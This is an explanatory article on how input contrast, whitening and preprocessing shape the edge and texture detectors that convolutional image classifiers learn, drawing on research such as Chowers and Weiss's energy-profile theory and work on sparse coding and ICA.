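# How input contrast and image preprocessing change the edge and texture detectors a vision network learns

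## What are edge and texture detectors, and what is done to an image first?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "tench". For most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which start by comparing small patches of the image with a set of small patterns. The patterns begin as random numbers, and training on labelled photographs adjusts them so that the network labels more photographs correctly. After training, many of the patterns are edges, colour contrasts and fine textures. The mix depends partly on the photographs and partly on how engineers process them before training.

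### Filters, units and layers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale photograph, each pixel is a single brightness value, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour photograph has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation across the image, which is called convolution. The output is a new grid with a large value wherever the image matches the filter's pattern.

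The smallest filter that detects an edge is [-1, +1]. On two neighbouring pixels of 100 and 140 it gives -100 + 140 = 40, and on two equal pixels it gives zero. Halving the contrast moves both pixels half as far from their average of 120, to 110 and 130, and the response drops to 20. Adding 50 to both original pixels makes the picture brighter but leaves the response at -150 + 190 = 40, because the filter's weights sum to zero and the added brightness cancels. A filter of [+1, +1] responds to brightness but not to this change in contrast, giving 240 at both full and half contrast.

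A unit applies a filter, adds a constant called the bias, and in most designs replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the edge filter outputs 40 at full contrast and the bias is -30. The unit's response is then 10. At half contrast the filter outputs 20, the sum is -10, and the response is zero. Lowering the contrast can therefore eliminate a unit's response as well as weaken it. Because negative results become zero, a unit with the filter [-1, +1] responds only to dark-then-light edges, and detecting light-then-dark edges takes a second unit with the filter's signs reversed.

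A layer is a set of units that all work on the same input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes each hidden neuron as applying the same localised linear filter to the input. The paper's network, AlexNet, learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 weights. The second layer applies filters to the first layer's response grids, so its patterns are combinations of first-layer patterns spread over a larger patch of the photograph. Every later layer repeats this step on the output of the layer before it.

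### What the early layers contain

Two kinds of filter dominate the first layer of most trained networks. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour gives way to a roughly complementary one, blue to yellow for instance. Gabor filters respond to edges and stripes at one orientation. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, writes the vertical version as

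$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\left[\frac{x^2}{2\,\Delta W^2}+\frac{y^2}{2\,\Delta L^2}\right]\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\phi)$$

The cosine produces parallel light and dark stripes, and the exponential fades them out away from the centre, over a width ΔW across the stripes and a length ΔL along them. The spatial frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. At φ = 0 the filter is symmetric, with a bright bar in the middle. With a quarter-cycle shift, it is light on one side and dark on the other, which makes it an edge detector.

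A Gabor filter falls between a single pixel, which has an exact position but contains every spatial frequency, and an endless grating, which has one exact frequency but no position. Making the filter fade over a shorter distance narrows it in space but widens the band of frequencies to which it responds, as Field explains. Researchers used Gabor functions to describe cells in the visual cortex long before similar filters appeared in trained networks. According to *GaborNet* (2019), which proposes building Gabor filters into the first layer from the start, deep networks trained on real photographs, including AlexNet, tend to learn first layers made up mostly of Gabor-like filters.

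The most thorough inventory of the detectors that come next covers InceptionV1, a Google classifier from 2014. Researchers sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families by eye, using images computed to activate each unit, photographs that activated it strongly, and the weights between layers.

| Layer | Main families of units |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, colour-contrast detectors |
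| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts, broader colour-contrast detectors, lower-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, and hatched, coarse and fine textures |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, detectors for the absence of colour, borders between fine and coarse detail |
| mixed3b | Object boundaries, spirals and other curved shapes, parting fur, very small heads |

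Dynamically Typed, a newsletter on machine learning, puts the share of InceptionV1's first-layer filters that belong to the two standard families at 85%. These filters are unusually messy compared with the clean ones in other networks. The researchers guess that the training signal, which travels backwards from the output, reached the early layers only weakly, though they say they cannot check this. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which later made deep networks much easier to train. If the guess is right, a ragged filter can result from poor optimisation rather than from the images. Anyone who compares filters across two kinds of preprocessing therefore has to keep the training method the same.

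The second layer's shift-tolerant edge detectors, or complex Gabors, combine Gabor filters from the first layer. Those filters mostly come in pairs with opposite signs, like [-1, +1] and [+1, -1]. Once negative results are set to zero, pixels of 100 and 140 give 40 from the first filter and 0 from the second, and the reversed edge gives 0 and 40. A second-layer unit that adds the two results gets 40 either way, so it detects the edge but not which side is dark.

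Texture detectors become common in the third layer. A texture here is a repeated or fine-grained surface pattern, as opposed to the outline and arrangement of parts. The fourth layer contains fifteen units that compare textures across a border, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines in detail. Each responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other, such as where a sharply focused hummingbird meets a blurred background. The researchers used matrix factorisation to split the incoming weights into two groups. One group of third-layer units responds to high spatial frequencies and the other to low ones, almost regardless of orientation. Each detector adds the high-frequency group on one side of the border and subtracts it on the other, and does the reverse with the low-frequency group. Tests with synthetic patterns, rotated in steps, confirmed that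 each of the fifteen units responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations and that together they cover the full circle.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 units in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight take part in boundary detection. The network can therefore use texture to detect shape, but if blurring or shrinking has removed a photograph's fine detail, these detectors have much less to respond to. Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, in each case about 30% of the way through the network.

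Some families of detectors appear less consistently across networks. Fur detectors, for example, probably exist because ImageNet contains many dogs. The grouping into families is also provisional, because some units were inspected for only a few minutes and a single unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. Gorton (2024) reexamined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's responses using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature set was twice as large as the layer at conv2d0 and eight times as large at mixed3a and mixed3b.

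Filtering an image before it reaches a network's usual first layer changes what that layer learns to detect. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) compares one architecture with and without an extra pre-filtering layer. The first layer learned a mixture of Gabor-like filters and smooth blobs without the extra layer, but only sharply oriented filters with it. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) reports a larger difference in an AlexNet trained without labels. Most first-layer filters captured only colour when the network was trained on raw colour images, but they acted as edge detectors when the images first went through a Sobel filter, which replaces brightness with local differences in brightness. Both results come from inspecting the filters, which doesn't by itself show how the trained network classifies images.

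### Contrast and spatial frequency

"Contrast" has several definitions, and they disagree in ways that matter here. Peli (1990), in *Contrast in complex images*, reviews the main ones. Michelson contrast uses only the brightest and darkest values:

$$C=\frac{L_{max}-L_{min}}{L_{max}+L_{min}}$$

Michelson contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values divided by their sum. For pixels of 100 and 140 it is 40/240, or 0.167, and for pixels of 110 and 130 it is 20/240, or 0.083. Root-mean-square (rms) contrast is the standard deviation of the pixel values after dividing them by 255, so that they range from 0 to 1. The first two pixels are each 20 grey levels from their mean, so their rms contrast is 20/255, or 0.078. The second two are each 10 levels from their mean, which gives 10/255, or 0.039.

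Both measures halve, as the filter's response did. Adding 50 to both values in the first pair lowers Michelson contrast to 40/340, or 0.118, but leaves rms contrast and the response of [-1, +1] unchanged. Rms contrast is therefore the more natural measure for a linear filter whose weights sum to zero. It is also less sensitive to a few extreme values. Peli objects to Michelson contrast for whole photographs because one or two extreme points can determine it. For example, adding a single black pixel to a picture made up of 110s and 130s raises Michelson contrast from 0.083 to 1, but would hardly change rms contrast if the picture had ten thousand pixels.

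Neither number shows where in the picture the contrast lies, or at what scale. Peli proposes taking one band of spatial frequencies at a time and dividing its amplitude at each point by the local average brightness. His example is a coarse grating of relative amplitude $a_1$ with a finer one of amplitude $a_2$ added to it. The fine grating's local contrast ranges from $a_2/(1+a_1)$ on the bright stripes to $a_2/(1-a_1)$ on the dark ones, or from 0.067 to 0.2 if the amplitudes are 0.5 and 0.1. Halving both amplitudes changes the range to 0.04 to 0.067, so the local contrast falls to a third of its earlier value on the dark stripes but only to three fifths on the bright ones. A plain convolution doesn't divide by local brightness, so its response to the fine grating halves everywhere.

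Spatial frequency can also describe a whole collection of images. Any image is a sum of gratings of different frequencies and orientations, and the power spectrum records how much of the variation lies at each frequency. Photographs of the natural world have a characteristic spectrum, with more power at low frequencies than at high ones, because light at one point tends to resemble light at another, according to the textbook chapter *Spatial regularities*. The chapter gives the power as proportional to $1/f^{\,2-\eta}$, where η is a small correction. Other measurements give an exponent a little above 2. At exactly 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter.

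Fine detail is still a significant part of a photograph. Peli notes that bands one octave wide, each running from some frequency to twice that frequency, contain roughly equal energy in natural scenes. Each octave covers four times as many distinct gratings as the octave below it, each with about a quarter of the power, so the totals are similar. The filter [-1, +1] favors the finer gratings, which individually have less power. It multiplies the amplitude of a grating of f cycles per pixel by 2 sin(πf), which is 0.31 for a grating that repeats every 20 pixels and 2 for one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

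### Preprocessing, augmentation and normalisation inside the network

Three operations go by overlapping names, and they do quite different things to contrast.

Preprocessing is a fixed operation applied to every image, in training and in use. The software library PyTorch distributes a trained copy of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and lists the preprocessing steps for using it. The software resizes the image to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels (about 77% of the area if the image is square), and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values and divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

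The last step, usually called "normalisation", applies the same constants to every photograph, so it doesn't even out contrast between them. Red values of 100 and 140 become -0.405 and 0.280, a difference of 0.685. In a faded photograph where the same two points have values of 110 and 130, the difference is 0.34, still half as much.

These settings are part of the model, just as its weights are. PyTorch warns users that they must preprocess images before using a pretrained model and that "there is no standard way to do this". The sample code in Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, which describes another trained copy of ResNet-50, fetches the resizing and normalisation settings along with the network.

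Augmentation randomly changes images during training only. The same photograph may appear once cropped to the left half and once mirrored, or with its colours or contrast shifted, always under the same label. This is meant to teach the network to give the same answer despite such changes. Raschka's *Comparing Different Automatic Image Augmentation Methods in PyTorch* covers packaged schemes that choose the changes automatically, including AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix and TrivialAugment. Cropping can be either augmentation or preprocessing. In the usual ImageNet recipe, the software crops to a random region during training, which is augmentation, and always crops to the centre afterwards, which is preprocessing.

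Batch normalisation adjusts the responses of units inside the network rather than the pixels. During training, it takes each unit's responses across a batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses averages of the mean and standard deviation stored from training.

If the edge filter's responses across a batch average zero with a standard deviation of 40, batch normalisation turns a response of 40 into 1. The filter's response to the same edge at half contrast, 20, becomes 0.5. If every training photograph had half the contrast, the standard deviation would halve to 20, and the response of 20 would become 1. Batch normalisation thus cancels a change of contrast that all the images share but preserves differences in contrast between images. Removing those differences requires computing the mean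 and standard deviation from each image alone or from a neighbourhood within it, as in local contrast normalisation.

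## Why do edge detectors form at all?

Networks of different designs, trained on different photographs, learn similar kinds of first-layer filters. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) argue that the filters' balance between coarse and fine detail comes from the statistics of the photographs and from the training algorithm, and hardly depends on what the labels mean. They present evidence against the natural explanation that training for correct labels produces edge detectors because edges help with recognising objects.

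### The energy profile

Comparing two networks filter by filter is unreliable, because they can have the same filters in a different order, or different mixtures of them that carry the same information. Chowers and Weiss therefore measure all the first-layer filters together. They take filter-sized patches from the training images and compute their principal components, which are themselves patch-sized patterns. The first component is the pattern along which the patches vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers and so 27 components. In photographs, each component has roughly a single spatial frequency, and the broad, low-frequency ones have the most variance.

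The energy profile is the list of the filters' sensitivities to these components:

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k^{T}u_i\right)^2$$

Here K is the number of filters, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter k, and $u_i$ is component i, scaled to unit length. The product $w_k^{T}u_i$ is the filter's response to that component, so $e_i$ is the root-mean-square of this response across the filters.

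For example, in a patch of two neighbouring pixels, the pixels usually resemble each other, so the first component is their shared brightness, [1, 1]/√2, and the second is their difference, [-1, 1]/√2. A layer with the filters [+1, +1] and [-1, +1] responds to the first component with √2 and 0, and to the second with 0 and √2. Its sensitivity to each component is 1, so its profile is flat.

Random starting filters are almost equally sensitive to all spatial frequencies, but training makes them most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and leaves little sensitivity at either end. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, an eleven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on CelebA (faces of celebrities). Networks that started from different random weights had sensitivity profiles with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means the same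 shape. The correlation was still 0.98 when the number of first-layer filters changed. It was 0.80 to 0.92 between VGG11 and ResNet18, which has a different design. The correlation between trained and starting filters was close to zero, from -0.18 to -0.04.

### Random filters and random labels

A peak at intermediate frequencies would make sense for recognition, because very low frequencies often reflect the lighting and very high ones are often noisy. Human vision is also most sensitive to the frequencies in between.

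Chowers and Weiss tested whether recognition requires such filters by freezing the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and training only the later layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, this made almost no difference to accuracy or loss on either the training images or new ones, evidently because the later layers learned to compensate. The difference was more visible in shallower networks.

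However, CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for random filters. A layer of 64 filters computes 64 weighted sums of the 27 numbers in a patch, so even random weights preserve nearly all the information in it. AlexNet has only 96 filters for the 363 numbers in each of its larger patches, so freezing those filters at random values might hurt its performance more.

Chowers and Weiss also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. A large network can memorise such labels, but they define no categories to recognise, and there is no reason for any frequency band to suit the task better than another. The energy profiles were nevertheless almost the same as with the true labels, with correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA. The hump therefore doesn't depend on meaningful labels, which leaves the images and the training algorithm as possible causes.

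### A formula for linear networks

Chowers and Weiss derive the profile for a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters, doesn't set negative results to zero, and outputs the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over all positions in the image. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The error is the mean squared difference between output and label, and the learning rate η sets the size of each change.

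In this network, training treats each principal component separately. Let $\lambda_i^2$ be the variance of component i across the training patches, and let $b_i$ be its measured covariance with the labels. Up to constant factors, the weight that minimises the error is $b_i/\lambda_i^2$. Gradient descent starts near zero, and each step closes a fraction $\eta\lambda_i^2$ of the remaining gap. After t steps the weight is

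$$\frac{b_i}{\lambda_i^2}\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right]$$

The theorem assumes that labels have no real correlation with any single component. That would make $b_i$ zero in an infinite training set. In a finite one, some correlation remains by chance, and its typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$, because a component that varies more produces larger accidental covariances. Substituting $\lambda_i$ for $b_i$ gives

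$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}$$

The filters in this model therefore come from coincidences between patches and labels. Random labels produce these coincidences as well as true labels do, so the formula doesn't depend on the labels.

For a numerical example, take a learning rate of 0.5 and a component of variance 1. After 100 steps, $(1-0.5)^{100}$ is practically zero, so the sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. For a component of variance 0.01, the remaining gap is $0.995^{100}$, or 0.606, and the sensitivity is (1 - 0.606)/0.1, or about 3.9. Adding an even weaker component shows how the hump arises:

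| Training steps | Variance 1 (broad shading) | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.0001 (finest detail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Limit | 1 | 10 | 100 |

At first the filters are most sensitive to broad shading, because gradient descent learns high-variance components fastest. By 100 steps they are more sensitive to the middle component, but still barely respond to the finest detail. If $\eta\lambda_i^2$ is small, sensitivity peaks at a variance of about 1.26/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps halves the variance at the peak. If power falls as 1/f², the frequency at the peak becomes about 1.4 times as high. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, also find an ordered progression in linear convolutional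 networks, which they describe as a series of stage-like transitions.

If the learning rate is below 1 divided by the largest variance, the sensitivity approaches $1/\lambda_i$ as training continues. Multiplying a component with standard deviation $\lambda_i$ by $1/\lambda_i$ gives every component the same variance in the output, which is whitening. Training that stops earlier whitens only the strongest components. In the example, the component of variance 0.01 starts with 1% of the variance of the strongest component. After 100 steps, this share rises to 0.01 × 3.9², or about 16%, in the filters' output. Earlier theories of vision derived similar partial whitening by assuming that an early visual system should remove redundancy but avoid amplifying noise. Training here has no such goal, and the cutoff depends on how long it lasts.

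The derivation also assumes that the starting weights are small, that the training set contains a very large number of patches, and that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated. The last assumption is false for photographs, in which nearby patches look alike. Chowers and Weiss did check the assumption about labels on CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, and found correlations close to zero for every class and component.

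The proof also has a weak step. It treats the size of each chance correlation as practically fixed in a large training set, because the spread in that size shrinks to zero as the set grows. But the average size shrinks at the same rate, so the spread remains about 75% of the average however many images there are. The formula is therefore better read as a typical profile than as the exact profile for one set of labels. Measurements are needed to show how well it describes real networks.

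### How well the formula fits real networks

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with nonlinear networks by fixing the learning rate and choosing the number of steps t that gave the best match. The correlation averaged 0.90 over five ImageNet models. It was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA, and between 0.91 and 0.96 on five two-class tasks, such as dogs against cats. For random starting filters it was 0.1. The choice of t moves the peak, and correlation ignores overall scale, so these figures are stronger evidence for the shape of the hump than for its position or height.

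A more direct test is to measure whether the first layer removes correlations between neighbouring positions. In the original red, green and blue values, the correlation between positions 10 pixels apart was above 0.5, and passing the images through 64 random filters hardly changed it. After 64 learned filters it was around 0.2, while perfect whitening would have brought it to zero. The learned filters therefore remove much of the correlation, as the theory describes, although the training objective has no term for doing so.

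When Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in every image patch, the profile changed as the formula predicted from the new variance. Labels can also affect the first layer's profile. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly a chosen component appeared in them, then divided the sorted images into ten equal classes. With the fifteenth component, the correlation between the resulting profile and the profile from random labels fell to around zero. Object categories are usually too weakly related to any one component to have a visible effect.

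This experiment goes slightly beyond the theorem. The classes depended on the square of the component, and so not on its sign, which means the component itself could have been uncorrelated with the labels. A linear network could have learned little from such a relationship, but VGG11 responded to it.

### What the profile leaves open

A filter bank can have the right energy profile without containing an edge detector. The two-pixel layer with the filters [+1, +1] and [-1, +1] had sensitivities of 1 and 1. These stay the same if we replace the filters with [√2, 0] and [0, √2], each of which responds to only one pixel. The new filters are the sum and difference of the old ones, each divided by √2, and any such rotation of a set of filters leaves the profile unchanged. The profile therefore determines how sensitive the layer is to each frequency, but not whether its filters are edges, dots or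 gratings that fill the whole patch.

Nothing in the linear network favors edges, either. Its output depends only on the sum of its filters, so every filter receives the same update at each training step, and the network can't develop edge detectors with different orientations.

In practice, training can also change a filter bank's overall sensitivity to different frequencies without turning its filters into edge detectors. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares untrained first-layer filters with filters that four different learning rules produced on CIFAR-10. All five sets looked like patches of opposed colours rather than oriented Gabor filters. A score for how far a filter concentrates on one frequency averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 without training, a small difference given a standard deviation of around 0.5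 in each set. On the same dataset, however, Chowers and Weiss found that trained energy profiles bore no resemblance to the starting ones. Together, these results are consistent with a change in sensitivity without edge detectors, but the comparison is rough because the networks differed.

### Why edges are more than a power spectrum

The energy profile and the linear theory use only second-order statistics, meaning the variances of pixels and the correlations between pairs of them. For a collection of photographs, these amount to the power spectrum. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain that an edge is a sum of many gratings whose phases line up at one place. The power spectrum measures how strong the gratings are but not whether they line up. A photograph with scrambled phases looks like noise, whereas one with a flattened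 power spectrum is still recognisable.

The condition for whitening shows the same gap. If x is a patch and the rows of W are the filters, whitening requires

$$W^{T}W=\langle xx^{T}\rangle^{-1}$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over patches. Rotating any solution W gives another solution, so there are infinitely many. Bell and Sejnowski compared three, using 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Principal component analysis gave gratings that covered the whole patch. Zero-phase whitening (ZCA), which changes the picture as little as possible, gave small spots that each compared one pixel with its surroundings. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent and not merely uncorrelated, gave local filters, most of them with a definite orientation.

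These independent filters also had the sparsest outputs, close to zero on most patches and large on a few. Bell and Sejnowski measured sparseness by excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and long tails. It was 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for ZCA and 3.74 for the principal components.

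A year earlier, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had made sparseness the explicit goal. Their algorithm describes a patch I(x, y) as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and minimises

$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),\qquad S(z)=\log(1+z^2)$$

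The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the patch, and the second penalises spreading the description over many patterns. The parameter β sets the balance between them, and σ is a scaling constant. If σ is 1, two patterns with a strength of 1 each have a total penalty of 2 log 2, or 1.39, while one pattern with a strength of √2 has the same total energy but a penalty of log 3, or 1.10. The algorithm therefore favours patterns that can each account for a large part of a patch.

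The algorithm learned 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of the American northwest. Most were local, oriented and confined to a band of frequencies about 1.1 octaves wide. In tests on artificial images, it recovered single pixels from images composed of a few bright or dark pixels, and full-width gratings from images composed of a few gratings, which showed that it doesn't turn every input into Gabor filters. It learned edge-like patterns from photographs because edges describe photographs efficiently.

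Olshausen and Field found that the principal components of natural images looked the same as those of images with the same amplitude spectrum but random phases. Methods that use only second-order statistics, such as principal component analysis, can't distinguish the two kinds of image, even though only the natural images contain edges.

Preprocessing contributed to these results. Olshausen and Field first whitened their photographs, because reconstruction error otherwise gives most weight to low frequencies, and removed the highest frequencies to suppress artefacts of the pixel grid. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on their own photographs, its building-block patterns were edges that extended across the image patch. On Olshausen and Field's preprocessed images, they were local Gabor patches at several scales. Bell and Sejnowski attribute part of this difference to preprocessing.

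### Local filters without a sparseness goal

Sparse coding and ICA are designed to produce sparse or independent outputs. A classifier isn't trained for either, so the success of those methods doesn't by itself explain why AlexNet has Gabor filters. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, examined whether ordinary classification training can produce local filters when the images have sharp edges.

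The training images, each 28 by 28 pixels, were made by drawing smooth random patterns and passing every pixel through a function that levels off at high and low values. Multiplying the pixel values by a large gain before this step pushes most of them to one of the two extremes, leaving sharp boundaries between light and dark regions. The network had to distinguish images with small regions from images with regions about twice as wide. Each of its 100 hidden units was connected to all 784 pixels, so the design did not restrict any unit to a small area of the image.

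The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half its units developed weights concentrated in one small region, and the rest developed wave-like patterns across the image. Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the training on Gaussian images, which look blurred but have the same variances and pairwise correlations. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit developed localized weights. Since these second-order statistics were identical in both experiments, they can't be the cause of the local filters.

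Early in training, errors on the sharp-edged and the Gaussian images followed the same course, then diverged at about the time the weights began to concentrate. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that even a deep linear network learns only from means and covariances, so no theory of such networks can describe this later stage. The same limit applies to Chowers and Weiss's formula.

For a single unit with weights w, the mechanism has a fairly simple form. Leaving out the details of the coefficients a and c and the averaging over the two classes, the weights change at the rate

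$$\dot w = a\,Cw + c\,\Delta T\,w^{\otimes 3}$$

C contains the pairwise covariances. ΔT contains the relationships among groups of four pixels that the covariances don't account for, and is zero for Gaussian images. It is multiplied by products of three weights. With only the covariance term, the weights settled into a few waves and didn't become local however high the gain. When the ΔT term was included, they became more concentrated as the gain rose. Ingrosso and Goldt also decomposed ΔT into simpler patterns, much as principal component analysis decomposes a covariance matrix. The leading pattern was a local bump, and its width closely tracked that of the learned filter.

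Ingrosso and Goldt used synthetic images, and fully connected networks trained on real photographs don't develop local filters without special constraints. In a convolutional network, the design restricts each filter to a small patch, so training only has to produce a local pattern within it. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) tracks the excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs in three deep convolutional networks during training on ImageNet, and finds that the Gabor filters form when the layer picks out strongly non-Gaussian features. The timing doesn't establish the cause, but the result matches what Ingrosso and Goldt found in their controlled setting.

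Not all non-Gaussian images produce local filters. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) derived equations for a single unit on the same kind of task and found that the distribution of individual pixel values determines whether its filter becomes local. If the excess kurtosis of the pixel values is sufficiently negative (the minimum is -2, for pixels that are always either -1 or +1), weights that are already large in some neighbourhood grow faster than the others, and the filter becomes local. If it is sufficiently positive, the filter spreads into a wave. Simulated units almost always followed this rule across 30 random starting points for each type of image. Small networks with ten hidden units generally followed it too, though less cleanly when all the weights could change.

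ICA differs in that it works with either sign of excess kurtosis. On artificial data whose pixel values had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, Lufkin and colleagues found that ICA learned local filters, whereas a trained unit should learn wave-like ones according to their theory. Tests on real photographs could help show how much the condition matters for classifiers, but they leave that comparison to future work.

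If the condition held for photographs, the choice of preprocessing would affect whether a network learns local filters. Halving the contrast of every image leaves kurtosis unchanged, because the fourth moment and the squared variance shrink by the same factor. Raising the contrast until many pixels are pure black or white makes excess kurtosis more negative, which should favour local filters. Whitening could do the opposite, since Bell and Sejnowski measured an excess kurtosis of 4.5 for pixels whitened with ZCA. Their ICA filters were still local on whitened photographs, so training a classifier on such images would be a good test of the theory.

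Orientation remains harder to explain than locality. Lufkin and colleagues found no preferred orientation in their model's filters, and suggest that adding noise to the model, as earlier work on efficient coding did, might produce one. Sparse coding and ICA do learn oriented filters from photographs, so the images evidently contain the necessary structure. We still lack an account of how training a classifier extracts it.

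## What do rescaling, whitening and local contrast normalisation do to the filters?

In the linear theory, a filter bank's sensitivity to a component depends on how much that component varies in the images. Preprocessing changes this variation, so it should change the filters. Several common preprocessing steps are linear, as are first-layer filters, so a network could undo these steps exactly by adjusting its first-layer weights. The steps still matter because they change how quickly gradient descent learns each component.

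### Subtracting a mean and dividing by a constant

Suppose that the software subtracts μ from every pixel and divides by s. A filter with weights $w_j$ and bias b then computes

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{s}+b=\sum_j \frac{w_j}{s}\,x_j+\Big(b-\frac{\mu}{s}\sum_j w_j\Big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary filter on the original pixels, with rescaled weights and a different bias. With PyTorch's constants for red, 0.485 and 0.229, the filter [-1, +1] on normalised values is the same as [-4.37, +4.37] on the original ones. Its bias doesn't change because its weights sum to zero. For [+1, +1], the bias drops by 4.24. A network can therefore compute from the original photographs anything it can compute from normalised ones. The one exception is at the borders of the image, where many networks pad with zeros, because a zero means average red after normalisation but no red before it.

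Rescaling can still affect training. If every pixel's distance from the mean is multiplied by c, a filter w on the new pixels acts like the filter v = cw on the old ones. By the chain rule, the error's gradient with respect to w is c times its gradient with respect to v. Each training step changes v by c times the change in w, so v moves as if its learning rate were c²η, where η is the learning rate for w. Halving the contrast therefore has the same effect as quartering the first layer's learning rate and halving its starting weights. This holds for any network trained with plain gradient descent. The biases and later layers keep their original learning rate.

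The linear formula shows what this does to the filters. If preprocessing multiplies component i by $m_i$, then its standard deviation $\lambda_i$ and its chance covariance with the labels both change by that factor. Converting the learned weights back to the original pixels gives the sensitivity

$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{1-(1-\eta\,m_i^2\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

In the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and 100 training steps, the component of variance 0.01 had a sensitivity of 3.9 and the strongest component had one of 1. At half contrast, every $m_i$ is 0.5. The remaining gap for the weaker component is $(1-0.00125)^{100}$, or 0.882, so its sensitivity falls to (1 - 0.882)/0.1, or about 1.2. The strongest component stays at 1. Lower contrast therefore has the same effect as stopping earlier, and leaves the filters with less preference for detail. Training for 400 steps instead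 of 100 brings the weaker component's sensitivity back to 3.9.

Higher contrast can prevent a weight from converging. Doubling the contrast in this example makes $\eta m_i^2\lambda_i^2$ equal to 2 for the strongest component, so its weight keeps jumping between zero and twice its target.

Subtracting the mean also helps keep training stable. Chowers and Weiss's proof assumes that patches average to zero. If red values have a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, their mean square is 0.288 before subtraction and 0.052 after it. Leaving the mean in would make the shared-brightness component about 5.5 times as strong. A learning rate low enough to keep that component stable would slow learning for all the others.

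These sensitivities were derived for a linear network, and common training methods weaken them. Batch normalisation directly after the first layer, as in ResNets, cancels any contrast change shared by all the images. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights also stays the same, and training proceeds almost exactly as before. The only difference comes from a small constant that batch normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero.

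Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This cancels one of the two factors of c, so halving the contrast only halves the effective learning rate. The derivation applies best to older networks trained with plain gradient descent and without batch normalisation.

### Amplifying a single component

The formula also predicts what happens if preprocessing changes only one component, and Chowers and Weiss tested this prediction. They wrote each patch as a sum of its principal components and multiplied only one of them by a constant α greater than 1. They did this for all overlapping patches, and adjusted the spacing between filter positions because neighbouring patches share pixels. They treated every image the same way, so the component gained no new relationship with the labels.

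VGG networks trained on these images had similar energy profiles whether the labels were true or random. The formula described both profiles when Chowers and Weiss used the new variances in it. Since the change to the images is reversible, this is good evidence that preprocessing can alter the filters without removing any information.

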